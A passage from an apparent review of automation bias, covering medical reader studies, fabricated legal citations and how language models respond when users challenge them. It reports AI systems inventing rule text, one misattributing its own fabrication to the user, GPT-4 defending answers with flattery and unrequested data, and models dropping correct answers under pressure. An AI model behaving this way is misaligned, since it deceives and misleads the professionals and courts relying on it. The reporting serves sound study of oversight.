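*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026; full results in *Radiology*, July 2026), a more recent study, measured missed cancers directly. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they assessed the same mammograms with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The errors were the tool's own, but the researchers selected cases so that it missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms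 on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Experience did not prevent these misses, but the study did not include less experienced readers, so it can't show whether they would have missed even more.

False alarms were much less of a problem. The readers correctly cleared 21% of the false-alarm cases without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram where the AI marked three areas. Six of the ten readers had called for a further examination without AI, but only two did after seeing the marks. Readers could inspect a marked area and dismiss it, but they had no mark to inspect when the AI missed a cancer.

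The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes to see whether they searched less. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' gaze paused on a point 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. On false alarms, each pause lasted 0.54 seconds on average, compared with 0.56 without AI. Taib and colleagues, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, interpret the less frequent pauses as reduced search effort. They add that correct AI suggestions did not change how the readers searched.

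The differences are statistically significant but very small. Readers took about 25 seconds over a mammogram with no AI marks, and the first difference amounts to less than one pause in that time. These differences alone seem unlikely to have nearly halved the number of cancers found. Where the readers looked may matter more. In an earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. The same habit would make them more likely to miss a cancer in the areas they skimmed.

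Readers using AI can find more cancers overall in breast screening even while missing more of the ones that the AI misses. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. Because of how its cases were selected, the study by Taib and colleagues greatly exaggerates how often readers miss cancers that the AI misses. But a reader who expects cancer in most of the images probably searches harder than one who expects it in about one woman in 200, so the drop in readers' detection of each cancer that the AI misses could be larger in practice than in the study.

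### Professors and residents

With an accurate AI, the people who catch the most errors do not necessarily get the best results. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear, nose and throat doctors at a Korean hospital to diagnose 100 images of eardrums. Three months later the doctors diagnosed the same images with predictions from a real AI, which was right on 95 of them. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published counts, and some values are ranges because the counts do not give the outcome of every case.

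| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 79% | 65% | 54% |
| Accuracy with AI | 90% | 94% | 87% |
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis when it differed from their first one | 66% | 84% | 80% |
| Final diagnosis right when the AI was right | 91% | 95–96% | 89% |
| Final diagnosis right when the AI was wrong | 73% | 56–68% | 32–40% |

The professors were best at catching the AI's errors, and the junior residents were worst. When junior residents rejected the AI's diagnosis, they were right only 8 times out of 48. But with AI, the senior residents were more accurate overall than the professors, because the AI was usually right and the senior residents followed it more often. The professors' advantage in catching errors applied to only five of the 100 images.

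Across all 1,300 readings, doctors using AI corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones. The AI's prediction differed from the doctor's first, correct diagnosis in only 13 of those 46 cases. In the other 33, the AI's prediction matched it, so wrong advice cannot explain the change. Yi and colleagues think the doctors judged the same image differently three months later.

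This study avoids the problem of unrealistic error rates, but its catch rates are based on only five images and a few doctors. It also used only images on which two specialists agreed, which probably removed the hardest cases. The doctors always worked without AI first, so some of the improvement may come from learning in between.

Junior doctors can also make up for inexperience by asking for help. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 intensive-care physicians assess six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulated ward had a patient mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI, and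 could then revise their choice. They also said whether they would stop a machine from automatically giving the recommended treatment.

Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Seniors, who had at least five years of intensive-care experience, stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and juniors 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. If those requests count as catches, juniors caught 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. A ward that relies on juniors asking for second opinions needs a senior doctor who is free to give them.

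About a fifth of the physicians had been involved in AI research, and this had no detectable effect on the main results. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, gave way and accepted a recommendation they had meant to stop.

The catch rates are much higher than in the mammography studies, probably because the errors were extreme overdoses or underdoses. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the rate. The physicians were also under no time pressure, and time pressure made errors larger in the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. And they knew that nobody had yet tested the AI in live use on patients.

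Eye-tracking data, available for half of the physicians, suggest that they recognised the errors from the recommendations themselves. After seeing an unsafe recommendation, they looked more at the AI screen, but no more than usual at the chart, the monitor or the patient. A physician can recognise an absurd dose without looking anything up, but a dose that suits most patients and would harm this one is harder to catch because the physician has to go back to the patient's data.

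### Experts who reject correct advice

The professors in the ear study lost some of the AI's benefit by departing from correct advice, and experts in other fields have lost more. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, asked 22 endoscopists to judge whether videos of Barrett's oesophagus showed cancerous or precancerous tissue, with and without a real AI system. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer. According to the researchers' counts, the AI was right in 85% of the readings, while the endoscopists were right in 69% without AI and 74% with it.

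In 16% of all readings, the endoscopists gave a wrong answer although the AI's was right. In most of these readings, their first answer was wrong and they kept it. When the endoscopist was wrong at first and the AI was right, experts switched to the AI's answer in 16 of 57 readings (28%), and the other endoscopists did so in 70 of 183 (38%). When the endoscopist was right at first and the AI was wrong, both groups switched to the AI's answer in just under 30% of readings. The experts therefore accepted correct advice less often than the others but were no better at resisting wrong advice.

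Only a handful of the endoscopists were experts, so these differences could be due to chance. Roser and colleagues do report a statistically significant difference in how often experts abandoned a right answer that the AI agreed with, which they did more than the others, but this is based on five readings by experts and six by the others. They attribute such cases to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use advice from a machine. In interviews, many of the endoscopists could not explain why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right".

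Professionals may also overestimate their own skill. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people could judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example because it credited the student's effort. Without AI, the tutors were right 70% of the time and the lay people 71%, so the tutors' training gave them no measurable advantage on this task. Both groups then saw judgments from GPT-4, which the researchers had arranged so that 80% were right.

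| GPT-4's judgment shown without an explanation | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers when GPT-4 was wrong | 66% | 75.5% |
| Wrong answers when GPT-4 was right | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 70.3% | 74.2% |

The tutors were somewhat better at resisting the AI's wrong judgments, but they rejected enough right ones to end up slightly less accurate overall, though this difference was only marginally significant. The AI was about ten points more accurate than they were, but using it improved their accuracy by less than one point.

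Whether tutors or lay people are more accurate depends on how often the AI is wrong. The tutors' error rate was 9.5 percentage points lower than the lay people's when GPT-4 was wrong and 7.2 points higher when it was right. If both groups behaved the same way at other AI error rates, the tutors would be more accurate only with an AI that was wrong in more than about 43% of cases. An experiment in which half of the advice was wrong would therefore make the tutors look like the better reviewers, although they would do worse than lay people with any AI that a school would want to use.

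AI advice may also help specialists less because they already know more. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists in blood diseases. Misleading suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. Specialists who gain nothing from an AI may still be the best people to review its output, but only if they are usually right when they overrule it, which employers can't infer from a job title.

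### Does regular use weaken the ability to check?

Even a good reviewer might get worse after months of working with AI. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

A 2025 study compared examinations that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the adenoma detection rate in these examinations fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. Doctors need to be able to spot adenomas without AI's help to catch the ones it misses.

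The study was observational, so the fall may have had other causes. Clinics that adopt AI may become busier, and tired doctors find fewer adenomas. Doctors may also use AI on the patients most likely to have adenomas and examine the others without it, which would lower the unassisted detection rate even if their skill had not changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats such before-and-after comparisons as a reason for further research, not as proof, and notes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

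If the fall is real, doctors may have lost skill or may only be paying less attention. Doctors who have forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like need retraining, while those who have become used to waiting for the AI's signal may recover within days. Researchers could test which explanation is right by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then having all of them work without it and recording how quickly any difference disappears.

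A loss of unassisted skill also has to be weighed against what AI adds when in use. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, also described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI assistance raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic that always uses AI could therefore have a much higher detection rate than before, even if its doctors' unassisted rate fell by six percentage points. The loss would show when the system was down, a doctor moved to a hospital without it, or the AI missed something.

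The Barrett's study is only slightly reassuring. When Roser and colleagues took the AI away, the endoscopists became less confident but no less accurate. However, they had already seen the same videos with the AI's assessment and may have remembered it. A single experiment is also too short to reveal a gradual loss of skill.

Long use might also affect checking by giving people good reason to stop expecting errors. The study by Taib and colleagues used readers with little experience of AI, so it can't show what happens after years of mostly correct output. In an editorial on the study, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system may not notice when an update to the AI or the mammography machine makes the system perform worse. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images that represents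 its own patients.

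## What makes an AI output easy or hard to check?

Checking an AI output means testing it against evidence that does not come from that output. This is easy when there is a clear standard of correctness, the professional can get independent evidence, and comparing the output with that evidence takes much less effort than redoing the work. Radiologists reading mammograms have a clear standard, because the woman either has cancer or does not. But the independent evidence, such as a biopsy, usually arrives after they have decided, so at the time they can only look at the image again. In other professional work, outputs range from those a computer can check almost completely to those nobody can check.

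| AI output | What counts as correct | Independent evidence | Effort of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Every step follows logically | A proof-checking program | Almost none for the reader |
| Code with good tests | The program gives the expected results | The tests | Little, once the tests exist |
| Citation | The source exists and contains the quoted words | An official or library database | A few minutes |
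| Summary of a long document | It is faithful and omits nothing important | The document | Up to a full reading |
| Strategic recommendation | No agreed answer | Partial, and often years late | Up to a whole new analysis |

For a computer-checked proof, the AI writes each step in a formal language such as Lean, and a separate program confirms that the step follows from earlier ones. A mathematician can then accept the proof without trusting the AI or even following the argument, but still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

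Tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they can miss errors on other inputs. If an AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests may also repeat the code's mistakes. Suppose a shop wants refunds rounded to the nearest penny, but the AI writes code that always rounds down. If the tests also count the rounded-down amounts as correct, the faulty code will pass.

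A reader can check a sentence in a summary by finding the matching passage in the document. Omissions are harder to check because there is no sentence to look up. The reader may have to read the whole document to find them, which is the work the summary should save. The mammogram readers had the same difficulty with cancers that the AI had not marked.

A strategic recommendation is even harder to check. If an AI advises a company to expand into Brazil and the company loses money there, the advice may still have been sound given what anyone knew at the time, and nobody will find out what would have happened otherwise. The professional can check the market figures, the arithmetic and the local regulations, but the recommendation can still be bad even if all of these are correct.

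### When is checking worth the cost?

Let *e* be the share of outputs that contain an error, *d* the catch rate, *L* the loss from an uncaught error and *c* the cost of checking one output. Checking pays on average if

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

In a hypothetical example, 5% of outputs contain an error, each uncaught error adds 1,000 minutes of later work, and each check takes 30 minutes. Without checking, errors add an average of 50 minutes of work per output. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors prevents 40 of those minutes, so checking saves a net 10 minutes per output. A reviewer who catches 14% prevents only 7, so checking adds a net 23 minutes. Checking saves time only if the reviewer catches more than 60% of errors (30 ÷ 50). Catch rates can fall over a long session, so a check that saves time at the start may no longer do so by the end.

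A quick check can save more time than a thorough one. In this example, if a five-minute check catches 40% of the errors, it saves a net 15 minutes per output, while the half-hour check that catches 80% saves 10.

The rule leaves out the time it takes to fix caught errors. If each takes 200 minutes to fix, catching it saves only 800 minutes, and the better reviewer's gain shrinks from 10 minutes to 2. The rule also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who spoils 2% of the sound outputs, losing 1,000 minutes each time, adds an average loss of 19 minutes per output, which more than cancels the gain.

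Checking saves less time as an AI makes fewer errors. If 3% of outputs contain an error and each error wastes 1,000 minutes, a half-hour check that catches every error only breaks even. Checking can still be worthwhile when errors are rare but severe. If one output in 1,000 contains an error that wastes 100,000 minutes, a half-hour check saves time overall as long as it catches more than 30% of the errors.

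The person who decides whether to check an AI output often does not bear the whole loss if the output is wrong. A lawyer who skips a check saves time, but an error may harm the client and the court.

### Fabricated citations in court

A language model can invent a court decision with a plausible name, date and quotation. A lawyer can usually detect this in minutes by looking up the decision, yet many invented citations reach courts.

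*AI Hallucination Cases*, kept by Damien Charlotin, is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases in the UK by early September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*).

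Many of the people responsible are not lawyers. In October, the legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 US cases in Charlotin's database, 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October.

The quarterly total now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The latest figures may rise as people report more decisions. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the fall. This is plausible. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by Nature in November, that found new models almost never invent academic references. But professionals do not always use the newest models, and tools that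 retrieve real legal sources have also made errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools.

The database cannot show how common the problem is, because it leaves out the fakes that courts missed and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered. In each case, though, at least one person skipped a check that would have taken minutes. If looking up a citation takes two minutes and exposes every fake, and a fake that reaches court leads to 1,000 minutes of extra work, checking saves time on average whenever more than one citation in 500 is fake.

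Scientists skip the same check. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were to works that do not exist. Preprint servers, which host papers before formal review, and journals caught only a fraction of them.

### How an invented rule got past three solicitors

*Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026), a High Court judgment known as Cork v Smith, gives an unusually full account of how this happens. The law firm Pinsent Masons handed over 59 pages of a junior solicitor's conversations with its AI. Judge Mullen made no final findings of fact, partly because the junior solicitor had not given evidence.

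The case began with a routine application by an insolvency practitioner, who manages the affairs of insolvent companies. He was changing firms and needed the court to transfer his cases to a colleague. The draft order would also have released him from liability in each case. On 20 March 2026, the judge asked what power the court had to do that for liquidations.

The junior solicitor asked the AI the question, and it cited a rule that is actually about inspecting court files. The solicitor then suggested Rule 12.37 of the insolvency rules, and the AI replied that paragraph 5 expressly covered release. When asked for the exact words, it gave a convincing quotation with a warning to verify them on the government's legislation website. The real paragraph 5 is about who may apply for a transfer and does not mention release.

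The solicitor emailed the quotation to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The senior associate had once looked for such a power and failed to find one, but assumed that the junior solicitor had now found it. The partner in charge took the quotation at face value and approved the letter to the court without opening the rule. The senior associate didn't open the rule either, and gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already checked it.

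On the afternoon the letter went out, the junior solicitor again asked the AI for the exact words of the rule. It gave the same invented text and again advised checking it. It then tried to search for the rule and failed. When the solicitor asked where the quotation had come from, the AI said it came from the solicitor's own message, although the AI had invented it ten days earlier. At 2.42 pm the AI gave its final warning and said that checking would take a few minutes. The solicitor sent the letter at 2.51 pm, having removed the quotation marks but still presenting the words as the text of the rule.

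The judge looked up paragraph 5, found nothing of the kind, and asked for an explanation. The junior solicitor drafted one with the AI, and the senior associate approved it. The explanation misled the court again by describing the invented text as a summary of several real provisions.

The judge relied on an earlier High Court decision, Ayinde (2025), which held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work they rely on. Mullen accepted that the two supervisors had not meant to mislead the court. They did not know the junior solicitor had used AI, and could expect a qualified solicitor to quote legislation only from a proper source. But either would have found the error by looking up the rule, and both should have done so.

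The judge was more troubled by the junior solicitor, who had let the AI do almost all of the thinking. Even so, the judge thought carelessness was a likely explanation and that contempt proceedings would be disproportionate. The firm had already reported the matter to the solicitors' regulator, and the published judgment publicly reprimanded the firm and the two supervisors. The judge added that if the firm had admitted the real cause at once and apologised, no further action might have been needed beyond covering the clients' costs.

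The firm's AI policy warned staff that output could be fabricated and told them to check it, and the AI's output repeated this advice several times, but nobody looked up the rule. A required step, such as attaching a copy of the official text to the draft, might have worked better because the supervisors could have seen that the copy was missing.

### Errors that a citation check misses

Some legal errors are harder to expose than an invented rule. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports a breakdown by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 AI errors in US court filings. In 53%, the case did not exist, which a search for its name would have shown. In 20%, the filing quoted words that were not in the decision, which a lawyer can discover by searching the decision for them. In the other 26%, the filing misrepresented a real case, and somebody has to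 read and understand the decision to find the error.

Such an error can be as small as a missing condition. Suppose a court rules that an employer may read staff emails if it warned staff first, and an AI draft cites the case for the claim that employers may read staff emails. The case exists and addresses this question, so a citation check would not catch the error. But the missing condition decides the outcome for a client who never warned its staff. Over many edits to the same document, an AI can lose several such conditions.

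Cork v Smith involved a similar error. The junior solicitor asked the AI for the contents of section 173 of the Insolvency Act, which does deal with releasing liquidators. In the AI's version, if a court removes a liquidator, the court decides when the release takes effect. In the real section, a government minister, the Secretary of State, decides. The judge had asked about this very point. Confirming that section 173 exists would not have exposed the error.

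An accurate quotation may not support the argument built on it. The firm's second letter relied on a real paragraph of Rule 12.37, which lets an applicant ask for any other order that is "necessary or expedient" in connection with the transfer. The judge doubted that this gave the court power to release a liquidator, but had not heard full argument and left the question open. Anyone can confirm the rule's wording in a minute, but lawyers disagree about whether it supports the firm's argument.

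Some lawyers have removed the visible sign of an error without correcting the error. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a court telling a lawyer that quotations in a filing did not exist. The lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, deleted the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. In an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the legal claims that had rested on them, which the judge called a cover-up.

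Misrepresented cases probably make up more than 26% of the errors in real filings, because they are harder for courts to notice than cases that do not exist. Their share is likely to grow as models invent fewer citations. Suppose 1,000 AI drafts contain 30 fake citations and 20 misrepresented cases. Checking that every cited case exists catches 30 of the 50 errors, or 60%. If a better model invents only 2 citations but still misrepresents 20 cases, the drafts contain fewer errors, but the same check catches only 2 of 22, or 9%.

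### Asking the AI whether it is right

The quickest response to a doubtful answer is to question the AI that gave it. Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues studied what happened when BCG consultants did this with GPT-4. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports that 72 consultants had to recommend which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive techniques in GPT-4's replies.

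When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically defended it with more statistics and analysis. If they pressed further, it also apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but it did not change the recommendation. When challenged again, it used a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and friendly language. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 gave consultants large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and recommend checking facts outside the chat.

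The study does not establish how often persuasion made a consultant accept a wrong answer. A correct model would also defend its recommendation with figures and calculations, so these techniques are not in themselves a sign of error. But if GPT-4 defends its answers confidently whether they are right or wrong, the defence gives the consultant little help in telling which they are.

Downes (2026) objects that the study used a model from 2023 and that the assignment may not have had a correct answer. The second objection is weaker, because the assignment closely resembles the brand case in the earlier BCG experiment, which did have a correct answer, and the two studies share an author. The number of participants is also somewhat uncertain. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants, and the 72 may be the ones who tried to validate GPT-4's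 answers.

Newer models show a more mixed pattern. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) put simulated challenges to 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models apologised to the user, praised them or otherwise took their side in 85% of replies, but kept their original claim in 65%. Most apologies came with an unchanged claim, much as in the GPT-4 study. In legal advice tasks, 49% of replies deferred to an outside authority, often by recommending a professional, which is of little help when the user is already a lawyer.

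GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while an older, much smaller DeepSeek model did so in 40%. The researchers did not score whether the original claims were right, so a low rate could mean either that a model's claims were correct or that it kept to incorrect ones.

Models can also abandon correct answers when challenged. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a neutral "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, and a false claim that the answer was wrong changed between 15% and 34%. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes models whose written reasoning still reached the right answer after a challenge, but whose final answer switched to a wrong one. A professional who reads only the final answer would miss the mismatch.

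Ook Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured the harm and benefit of such challenges. He gave small open models multiple-choice questions, then replied that the answer did not seem right and asked whether they were sure. One model, Qwen3-4B, initially answered 66% of the questions correctly. When it had room for a full reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 questions, that is about 147 corrections and 90 new errors, which raised its accuracy to 71.7%. With room for only a short reply, it corrected far fewer answers and its accuracy did not improve.

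If *k* is the share of right answers that the model abandons and *r* the share of wrong answers that it corrects, challenging it raises accuracy only if its initial accuracy is below

*r* ÷ (*r* + *k*)

For Qwen3-4B on these questions, the threshold is 76%. If a model that was right 95% of the time had the same *r* and *k*, challenging every answer would lower its accuracy to about 84%. But *r* and *k* change with the questions. On an easier set, Qwen3-4B was right 86% of the time at first and still gained about 4 points, because it abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers. These are small models answering exam questions, so the figures may not apply to a large model drafting a contract.

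Asking an AI "Are you sure?" takes almost no effort, and a changed answer is a good reason to look something up. Accepting the new answer without checking it is risky, and an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that it is right. After being asked, Qwen3-4B was still wrong on about 193 of the 340 questions it had first answered wrongly.

Asking an AI for supporting evidence can fail in the same way. In Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 case in Charlotin's database, lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and opposing counsel questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also generated.

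More AI review is not necessarily better. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never personally checked its citations. Fourteen of the 60 cases cited in the brief did not exist. His client lost by default after he kept filing false citations, and the court later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

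Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues suggest using separate AI systems to criticise the first one's output. This could help if the second system consults the original sources and makes different mistakes. If both systems rely on the same false information, the second may agree with the first and miss the error. A model may also judge its own work leniently. The analysis reported by UA.News found that newer models favour their own texts over other people's more strongly than older models did.

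In Cork v Smith, the AI described Rule 12.37 correctly only after the junior solicitor pasted in the real text. It then said that the quoted words appeared nowhere in the rule and that the firm should withdraw the claim. By then the solicitor had the rule on screen and could have seen without asking that the words were missing.

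## Do explanations, confidence ratings and working order help?

An AI tool can explain its answer, show how likely it is to be right, or withhold it until the professional has answered. Explanations and confidence ratings have each reduced the harm from wrong AI advice in at least one experiment, but both can fail on the errors that matter most. Answering first tends to make professionals follow the AI less, whether it is right or wrong.

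### Explanations

An explanation should help because it gives the professional something to test. If an AI flags pneumonia on an X-ray and draws a box around part of the right lung, a radiologist can look there and judge whether the shadow is pneumonia. Without the box, the radiologist would have to search both lungs.

In a 2022 experiment, published in 2024, 220 US physicians each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice presented as coming from an AI. Radiologists had prepared the advice, which was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. One group saw local explanations, which were boxes around the parts of the image that supported the diagnosis. The other saw global explanations, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the condition.

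| | Local explanations | Global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped when the advice was right and made no clear difference when it was wrong. Even if the 2.5-point loss is real, the AI would have to be wrong in more than three quarters of cases for the boxes to produce worse results overall than the comparison images.

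But physicians who saw the boxes accepted the advice faster whether it was right or wrong, so the boxes do not seem to have helped by making people check. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind is better than none. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) compared advice with and without marks on the image and found that the marks helped physicians who were not radiologists, but all of its advice was correct.

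*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit when the AI was wrong. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first without AI, then with an AI's ratings, and finally with the ratings and heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the AI. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers changed 30% of the ratings by one category. In half of these cases the radiologists saw the AI's rating before giving their own, and in the other half afterwards.

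| Share of altered ratings that radiologists followed | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI's rating shown first | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| AI's rating shown second | 33.9% | 17.2% |

According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, heatmaps helped the least experienced radiologists most. When they saw the AI's rating first, heatmaps cut the share of altered ratings they followed from 41.7% to 20%. The most experienced still followed about one in six.

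The true benefit is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the heatmaps always came in the last round, when the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice. The researchers' adjusted estimate is a 44% reduction in the odds of following a wrong rating that came first, which would correspond to a fall in the rate from 36% to about 24%.

The way the researchers created the errors may also have helped radiologists catch them. They changed the AI's rating but may have left its original heatmap in place. If so, a radiologist could notice that a worrying rating came with a heatmap that showed nothing in particular. When a real AI misreads a mammogram, the same mistake shapes both the rating and the heatmap, so the two are more likely to agree. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists had prepared the boxes to match the wrong diagnoses, and the boxes gave no visible protection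 against these errors.

### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

The form of a language model's explanation makes a large difference. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. Some worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

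| Form of advice | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain is clearly different from zero (interval 5.3 to 19.2). For the list, following GPT-4 means choosing the top diagnosis. The results are ranges because the researchers counted cases separately by whether the explanation was also wrong.

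The paper interprets its results as evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot GPT-4's errors. The comparison with the list fits this, but radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a diagnosis alone. Some of the advantage also came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a diagnosis alone (75%). In cases where GPT-4 was right in all three forms or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the form, one unusually misleading case could considerably change the measured rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice.

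The researchers suggest that the list did so badly because five named possibilities look complete, so a radiologist choosing among them may stop thinking about a sixth. Doctors learn to list alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, but that habit requires them to come up with the alternatives themselves.

### How an explanation can make a wrong answer convincing

A wrong answer can come with reasons that are all true. Suppose an AI wrongly attributes a patient's chest pain to a strained muscle. It explains that the pain began after he moved furniture, that it gets worse when he twists, and that his heart tracing is normal. It leaves out that he has had only one blood test, taken too early to rule out a heart attack. A doctor who checks the three stated reasons against the record will find no error, and may be more confident in the wrong diagnosis than if the AI had given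 no reasons.

Marks on an image can mislead in the same way, because almost any image contains something that might be abnormal. One of the chest X-rays showed a dislocated joint at the collarbone. All 75 physicians who saw the correct diagnosis with a box on the image got it right. Of the 23 who saw a box with a wrong diagnosis, a thickened patch on the lining of the lung, only 3 found the dislocation.

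An explanation may also cover only part of the AI's work. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports interviews with radiologists who used an AI to stage cancer, which means classifying how far it has spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual tumour sites but not how the AI used those sites to assign a stage. If the AI found every tumour but assigned the wrong stage, a check that used only this explanation could miss the error.

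### Ratings of likely error

Professionals rarely have time to check every output closely, so confidence ratings could help by showing which outputs need the closest checking. This only works if wrong answers get lower ratings than right ones. In the chest X-ray experiment, they didn't, because the researchers gave each piece of advice a random confidence level between 65% and 94%. A real model's confidence can also be a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

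*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the follow-up to the trial of 44 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, tested ratings that came from several models. 72 physicians, all with at least ten hours of training in using language models, diagnosed six patients from written descriptions in a session of about 75 minutes. They could use their normal reference works and open a panel with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

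Half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw only the recommendation. For the others, the top of the panel also showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. Below it, next to the recommendation, were a percentage rating and a traffic light. Three models had rated each recommendation: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself. The average of their ratings determined the colour:

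- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual test accuracy
- orange if it was above that but below 100%
- green only if it was 100%.

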